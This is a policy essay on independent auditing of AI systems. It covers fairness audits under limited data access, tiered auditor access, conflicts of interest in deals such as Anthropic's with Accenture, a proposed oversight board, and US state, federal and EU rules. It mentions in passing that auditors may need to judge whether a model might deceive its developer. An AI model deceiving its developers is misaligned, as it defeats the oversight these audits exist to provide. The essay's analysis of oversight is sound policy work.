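1. The auditor gets only totals for each group, such as how many people the model wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only this when it examined a system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud in 2021, but its analysis still served as legal evidence of indirect discrimination.
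2. The auditor gets individual records with the model's predictions, or can query the model to obtain them. ProPublica had this kind of data on COMPAS.
3. The auditor gets individual records but no predictions, and has to build a copy of the model. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did something similar in 2023, when it built a copy of a system for detecting benefit fraud, though it had to use invented profiles in place of real records.

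The researchers used two public datasets. One covered 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and their model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 people on low incomes in New York, and the model predicted who had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it on the other 30%, repeating this with 100 random splits. They also created a version of each dataset with a much larger racial gap by changing many people's recorded race.

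The complete audit data gave a range of plausible values for the gap between the groups (a 95% confidence interval). The researchers then made the data worse and counted how many of the new estimates still fell within that range:

| What the auditor received | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group totals with noise (ε = 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
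| Individual records, but only 30% of them | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| Individual records, with 1% of one group's key values missing | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| Synthetic records (best of three methods) | 7% | Under 1% | 7% | Under 1% |

The totals in the first row came from the full audit data. They stayed accurate even with much more noise, and became unreliable only with very strong privacy settings or small samples. With 1,000 records, the auditor needed an ε of about 0.5 or more. Zaccour and colleagues think companies could safely publish such totals. But an auditor with only totals cannot investigate the cause of a gap or compare groups the company did not count separately.

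An estimate outside the range can still reveal a serious problem, as when the true gap is 30 points and the estimate is 25. With reasonably large and complete samples, auditors would rarely have drawn the wrong conclusion. Small samples were more likely to mislead auditors when the gap was small. In the parole case, the model disadvantaged Black people by seven percentage points, but more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 suggested that it disadvantaged white people.

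Synthetic data did worst. A program studies the real records and generates artificial ones with similar patterns, so the auditor can examine individual records without seeing any real person's. But whenever the real data contained a racial gap, the gap was smaller in the synthetic data. One method, PrivBayes, always made the groups look equal, even when the real gap was large. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that nobody should use synthetic data in place of real data to test for discrimination.

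Companies may also remove some of the features a model uses, such as age or employment history, from the records. This does no harm to the comparison if the records include the model's original predictions, but it does if the auditor has to run the incomplete records through the model again. When the records were rerun, removing only two or three of the least important features made the results unreliable in the insurance case, while in the parole case it took five to seven. When the gap was large, missing features made it look smaller. An auditor who doesn't know which features the model uses can't tell that any are missing.

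An auditor with no predictions could still get reliable results by copying the model, but needed far more data. In the parole case, the auditor needed about 160% more records to bring at least 90% of the estimates within the original range.

Real audits are probably harder than these simulations, in which the auditors compared only two groups and knew everyone's race and whether each prediction had come true. An auditor who wanted to study older Black women would have fewer records, so the results would be less certain. The smallest groups need the most privacy because their members are often the easiest to identify, but adding noise also distorts their results the most.

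The errors caused by synthetic data and missing features mostly hid discrimination, so a company could appear cooperative by sharing altered data that made its product look fairer than it was. Companies should therefore tell auditors what they removed and how much noise they added. For an important finding, one auditor could repeat the main test on the original records in a secure room and publish only whether the result changed.

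### What security costs small groups

METR's precautions require specialist staff, managed computers, monitoring software and outside tests. Much of this costs about the same for a small organisation as for a large one. For example, a basic programme costing $150,000 a year (an invented figure) would take up 1.5% of a $10 million budget but half of a $300,000 one.

OpenAI's general security terms for suppliers indicate what a large developer may expect of outside organisations, though they are not written specifically for auditors. Suppliers must screen staff who will handle OpenAI's data, train them in security and privacy every year, and ensure that they sign confidentiality agreements or are bound by equivalent duties. A consultancy does these things routinely, but a tenants' association that wants to examine a housing algorithm would have to set them all up from scratch.

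Working on company premises removes some of these costs. OpenAI provides Transluce with devices, workspace and computing free of charge. But staff time can cost more than equipment. Apollo plans to place six people at OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if they all work full time. That would be 40% of a year's work for a group with five employees. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which helps its independence, but a group without other funding could not afford to do this.

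The cheapest solution is to have small groups work only in a secure room and take no files away. The company then has little reason to demand a security certificate for their own offices. A university could run such a room for many groups and provide the security staff. A shared room would be a more attractive target for thieves, but the university could probably defend it better than twenty small charities could defend their own offices. A public or industry fund could pay participants for their time.

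### Shallow access for many, deep access for a few

Hurel and colleagues want the field to agree on common tiers of access. One way to widen participation would be to let many people in at the lower tiers and keep the highest for a few:

| Tier | Who might take part | What they could see | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone | The public product and noisy totals for each group | Noise |
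| Vetted | Academics, journalists and community groups with a specific question | Individual records or an unreleased product | A secure room and a fixed end date |
| Deep | A few specialist teams | A model's internals, company records and staff | Work on company premises, background checks and contracts |

The case for an open tier is that people in it add very little to the expected damage from leaks and can still do useful work. OpenAI already distinguishes between independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and "probing" by experts who try a model on real tasks from their field. A nurse could do this probing without learning how OpenAI trained the model.

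The objection to tiered access is that it gives civil society a lesser role. People at the open tier can report that a system harmed them, but specialists at the deep tier decide what caused the harm and whether it matters. Everyone else then has to trust the specialists, much as they had to trust the company before. Companies could also use tiers to claim that they have included community groups when they have only offered them a public product the groups could already test.

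This objection is partly overstated, because some civil-society groups, such as the non-profits METR and Transluce, already have deep access. The main division is between technical specialists and everyone else. This division is reasonable for interpreting a model's internal states, but much less so for reading complaints or minutes of meetings, which a tenants' organiser may understand better than an engineer.

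A fairer system would grant access for a particular question rather than give an organisation permanent access. A community group that found signs of discrimination at the open tier could apply to see the relevant records. If its members couldn't spend weeks in a secure room, they could nominate a statistician to go instead. The statistician would have to keep the records secret, but could tell the group whether its question could be answered, what the answer was, and whether the company had withheld anything needed to reach it.

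Specialists with deep access should also have to answer questions from people without it, or explain publicly why they can't. Otherwise the tiers would protect secrets but leave affected people with no influence over what auditors look for. If companies published how many groups had asked for deeper access and how many had received it, anyone could easily check whether groups can move between tiers in practice.

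## Who decides which auditors get access

AI companies usually decide who may audit them, and sometimes pay the auditors. An independent body could limit that choice by accrediting auditors, so that companies may hire only from an approved list, or remove it by assigning an auditor to each company. A law could also require companies to give certain people access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for vetted researchers who study large platforms.

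A company has reason to admit few auditors and to prefer lenient ones, because it loses money if an auditor leaks its secrets, while other people suffer much of the harm from a fault that nobody finds. A regulator may admit too many auditors or choose overly strict ones, since the public will blame it for a missed fault, but it loses nothing itself if a rival learns how a company trains its models.

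### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

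The accord leaves the choice of auditor to the companies. It sets no standards for auditors' qualifications or independence and no rules for handling conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and, like its competitors, would benefit from stricter entry rules, but that interest doesn't change what the accord omits.

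In December, the six signatories agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have held a meeting of its board committee.

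The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they must finalize the standards for the controls. An auditor hired that early could help improve the standards, but would then be auditing against rules it had helped write. The audits have no completion deadline, so a company that signed a contract on 31 December and received no report all year would still have met the hiring deadline.

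The reported terms give civil society no part in choosing the auditors or reading their reports. Campaigners had already asked for more openness. In a letter released on 9 September by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. A week later, groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory and independent. In that letter, also published by ARI (2026), they asked for transparent evaluations but not for civil-society groups to carry them out.

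### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

Eleven days before the accord, Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would supply it with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation.

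Accenture helps businesses and governments use AI, and Anthropic presents this experience as an advantage. This work also creates a conflict of interest, because Accenture earns money when its clients adopt AI. In December 2025, the two companies announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, Anthropic's model. A damaging report about Claude could make those consultants' work harder to sell.

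Anthropic will also pay Accenture, although it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic argues that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists yet. It is reasonable to start before one does, but Anthropic is rich enough to help create it. A billion dollars over five years would pay for 40 thorough audits a year, assuming each costs $5 million. Even a tenth of that money would give a common fund a useful start, though rival developers would have to accept auditors paid partly by Anthropic.

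Some people worry that a company could use its evaluators to avoid accountability. Anthropic replies that the evaluators make its accountability "more verifiable" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. How much outsiders can verify will depend on what Accenture is allowed to publish. Anthropic says that no standards exist for how embedded evaluators should report.

### Doubts about METR

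METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it needs companies to keep giving it access. METR says this need affected how hard it resisted redactions in its report on four developers.

A member of Redwood Research shares this worry, calling this kind of tension "pretty concerning" in the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*. The commenter said Redwood mostly avoids it, because losing its official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. METR could also survive such a loss by studying public models, but it would have to give up its reviews of confidential risk reports.

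METR responds to these doubts mostly by disclosing its terms and its view of any redactions. Its public criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports in May and November also help, since an auditor afraid of giving offence would probably not have published them.

Both times, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An auditor could easily reach that conclusion honestly, but it could also do so to keep its access. Anthropic could make these cases easier to tell apart by asking METR and Accenture to answer the same question separately and letting both publish their answers. Readers would then notice if one was consistently more lenient.

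The wider field is small, and people move between employers within it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, lists where its contributors work now. One writer has joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are not improper, but a researcher who may want a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer isn't paying them.

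### Who gets in when companies choose

Letting the company choose its auditors has security advantages. The company knows which secrets matter most, can check each auditor's precautions, and can withdraw access as soon as something looks wrong. But it can also turn away a critic and cite security, and nobody outside the company can check whether that was the real reason.

The non-profits that get access, such as METR and Transluce, offer technical skills that developers value. A tenants' association has little that a developer wants and might embarrass the company. Public money could help such groups develop expertise without first finding a corporate client. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support outside assessment through competitions, grants and other funding. That would pay for training and staff, but a group with a grant would still need a company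 to give it access.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

The usual model for supervising AI auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal. Firms that audit US public companies must by law register with the board. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine or bar firms that do bad work. The companies and brokers that these firms audit pay fees to cover the board's costs.

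A similar board for AI could examine confidential audit evidence that the public can't see. If METR said that a redacted passage made no difference to its conclusion, one of the board's inspectors could read the passage and check. Readers would no longer have to rely on METR's reputation alone, although they would have to trust the board.

The accounting board's membership rule is also worth copying. Only two of its five members may be, or have been, certified public accountants, so the profession it supervises can't hold a majority. An AI board could reserve most of its seats for people from outside the AI industry and the auditing business, including people from civil society. This would give civil society real influence with very little risk to security, because only a handful of people would need to see confidential inspection files.

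The accounting board's secrecy rule is a worse model. The board keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. That encourages firms to improve, but companies and investors may spend the year relying on an auditor whose weaknesses they don't know about, and AI developers can release several models in that time.

### Who hires and pays the auditor

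Even with an oversight board, a public company chooses and pays its own auditor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI auditor expects to make another $5 million in profit from a developer and then finds a serious fault. The auditor has a 30% chance of losing the contract if it reports the fault bluntly and a 5% chance if it plays the fault down. Playing it down is therefore worth 25% of $5 million, or $1.25 million. If an oversight board catches one such report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $12.5 million to make playing down the fault less profitable than reporting it bluntly.

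If an outside body assigns the auditor and pays a fixed fee, the developer can't end the contract and most of that $1.25 million disappears. The randomised trial of centrally paid environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, supports this. Under the old system, factories hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above. Once the auditors became more accurate, the factories polluted less.

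The trial doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough, because the researchers also assigned auditors to factories at random, sent other people to repeat some of the measurements, and in the second year paid auditors partly for accuracy. Repeating a chimney measurement is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer.

Assigning auditors to companies also creates a security problem, since a company might have to admit an auditor it considers careless. The assigning body could let the company object to an auditor by documenting a security weakness or a conflict of interest, and have a neutral party judge the objection. Assignment could help civil society if the pool of auditors included academics and non-profits, but it would not help groups that could not afford to meet the entry requirements.

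### Setting standards in a changing field

An oversight board needs standards for inspecting auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim, Sammy Martin and colleagues argue that publishing more standards could do harm, because competing and outdated ones would multiply and people would ignore them. They propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising auditing methods as the technology changes. They also want auditors to examine the whole development process, and want the people affected to have a say.

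The proposal suits a field in which a test can become obsolete within a year. But a board that often revises its standards gives lobbyists many chances to influence them. Large developers can send staff to every consultation, while a small charity may manage one. Publishing drafts and paying public-interest members to attend would reduce the imbalance.

Private bodies are already acting without such a board. Desai describes a joint scheme by AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines a conventional examination of an organisation's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discussed the case for making it a profession.

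A profession has to agree on what competent work looks like, which is hard in AI auditing. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, notes that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what the assessor wants to measure. People also disagree about which risks matter most. Even if a licence shows that an auditor is honest, trained and careful with secrets, it can't show that the auditor's tests work if nobody knows which tests do.

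### Licensing auditors

Several American proposals would license "independent verification organisations". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, written by campaigners for the idea, compares what these organisations would do to an "independent crash-test of the product" rather than an audit of a company's paperwork.

The most detailed proposal for licensing auditors is in the July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill associated with Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and disclose its sources of funding. It would also submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications, any subcontractors, and how it would make sure that developers corrected their faults. An official in the Department of Commerce would approve or reject the application, with advice from expert panels.

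The official would have to revoke the organisation's licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The organisation could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. This gives auditors a strong reason to report faults, but also to exaggerate them or to avoid developers with difficult models. An earlier draft included a liability shield for the verification organisations, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

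Under the bill, a non-profit that takes no industry money might meet the independence test more easily than a consultancy, and a smaller group could work as a licence-holder's subcontractor. But the bill defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. A housing algorithm that discriminated against thousands of applicants would fall outside this definition, so groups that work on discrimination could get a licence and still have no right to audit such systems.

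Under the bill, protection against catastrophe is also acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Technical training doesn't settle how many jobs or medical discoveries would justify a small chance of mass death, so the people exposed to that chance should help decide.

States are moving towards licensing as well. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) says that California has enacted SB 813, which asks a state agency to bring together working groups on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and forbids anyone who isn't on it to offer or carry out an AI audit. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing that could lead to a bill in early 2027.

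A register lets customers check an auditor's credentials, but a ban on unregistered auditing could be dangerous if it defines audits broadly. For example, a journalist who wanted to repeat the *Gender Shades* test could need the state's permission to look for discrimination. The safest rule would require registration only from auditors whose reports a company uses to show compliance, and would expressly exempt uninvited research on public products.

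Licensing could also concentrate the work in four or five organisations, so that one auditor's mistake would affect several developers, as Irregular's did.

### How a badly designed audit can fail

CDT supports outside assessment in principle but warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poor system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. A company with a certificate may find it easier to dismiss complaints, even about things the certificate did not cover.

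CDT gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. CDT says the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The audits must compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools do.

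In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others may have broken the law, used no hiring tool, or decided that theirs was exempt, and outsiders couldn't tell which. An accredited auditor would not have helped, because most of these employers published no audit. A public list of every employer that uses a hiring tool, including those that consider themselves exempt, would at least show campaigners which employers to investigate.

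### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers choose their own evaluators, within limits. Those who sign the Code's safety and security chapter agree to appoint qualified outside evaluators for models that could pose very large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and good security, and must protect commercial secrets. A developer that can't find anyone suitable after a proper search may go ahead without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

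Once a model is on the market, the developer gives an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the model's written reasoning. It must publish its criteria for judging evaluators' applications. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days.

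This is a better offer to academics and non-profits than an ordinary private contract because it has published criteria and a time limit. But the developer decides who meets the criteria. The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to in 2025.

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model and even its source code. The company can't choose the experts. The Commission can use this power when it lacks the information to judge whether a company has complied, or to investigate very large-scale risks. Civil-society researchers could be among the experts, but only if the Commission appoints them.

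### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and when they release a new model they must report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks. A developer can satisfy that requirement by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a critical first step, but says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

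New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with Illinois's SB 315. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, but only SB 315 requires an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028.

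The table compares the Code, the three laws and the July text of the FRONTIER Act:

| | Who audits | Access and secrecy | What the public sees | Openings for civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified outsiders whom the developer accepts | Strongest and least restricted versions of the model, with its reasoning; commercial secrets stay private | Summaries of safety documents, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Apply under published criteria |
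| California SB 53 | No audit required | No right of access; developer may redact trade secrets and security details | Safety framework; reports on new models | Report incidents to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | No right of access; incident reports go to the state | Safety framework | Test published promises from outside |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent third party, every year from 2028 | Rules on access to audit results and how long to keep them | Audit results, under the law's publication rules; safety framework | Compare audit results with outside tests |
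| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A third party the developer hires; for the largest developers, also a licensed organisation | Regulations to protect trade secrets; state attorneys general can opt in to receive reports | Safety framework, with reasons for redactions | Apply for a licence or work as a subcontractor |

None of the five gives a community group its own right to inspect confidential material. The Illinois law may still help these groups the most in practice, because it will require developers to submit to audits and publish the results, which campaigners can then challenge.

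A law that requires an audit also doesn't settle who chooses the auditor. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a third party every year to check that it followed its own framework. The developer could pay the auditor, but neither could have a "financial interest" in the other. The bill's definitions don't explain that phrase, so it isn't clear whether the rule would exclude a consultancy that earns money by installing the developer's products.

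Only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an assessment by a licensed organisation.

### The federal proposals

Proposals in Congress have differed on who should license auditors. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have given the job to the director of a federal AI standards centre, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, described the same draft's auditors as licensed by the states. The July text of the FRONTIER Act assigned licensing to the Department of Commerce.

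By December, Congress had three main bills before it, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that all three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in how far the government would replace the company's judgement:

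- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies.

Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for income or future contracts, and the state could vet them and punish them for leaks. But they might answer to politicians who want their country to win an AI race, and what they learn could stay inside government. Requiring them to publish their conclusions and explain each redaction would matter as much for transparency as their independence does.

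Anthropic has been circulating its own bill. In October, after Politico published a leaked draft, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and put the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom had earlier credited Anthropic with a tougher position than OpenAI's for saying that government should be able to block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors found unacceptably risky.

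Anthropic replied to critics that the draft's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. That doesn't answer the objection about licences. Dropping licences would make it easier for small non-profits to become evaluators, but also for a developer to hire a friendly firm with no track record. A simpler licence for low levels of access, with strict independence rules for anyone whose report could clear a model for release, would keep most of the benefit for small non-profits while preventing developers from choosing friendly firms.
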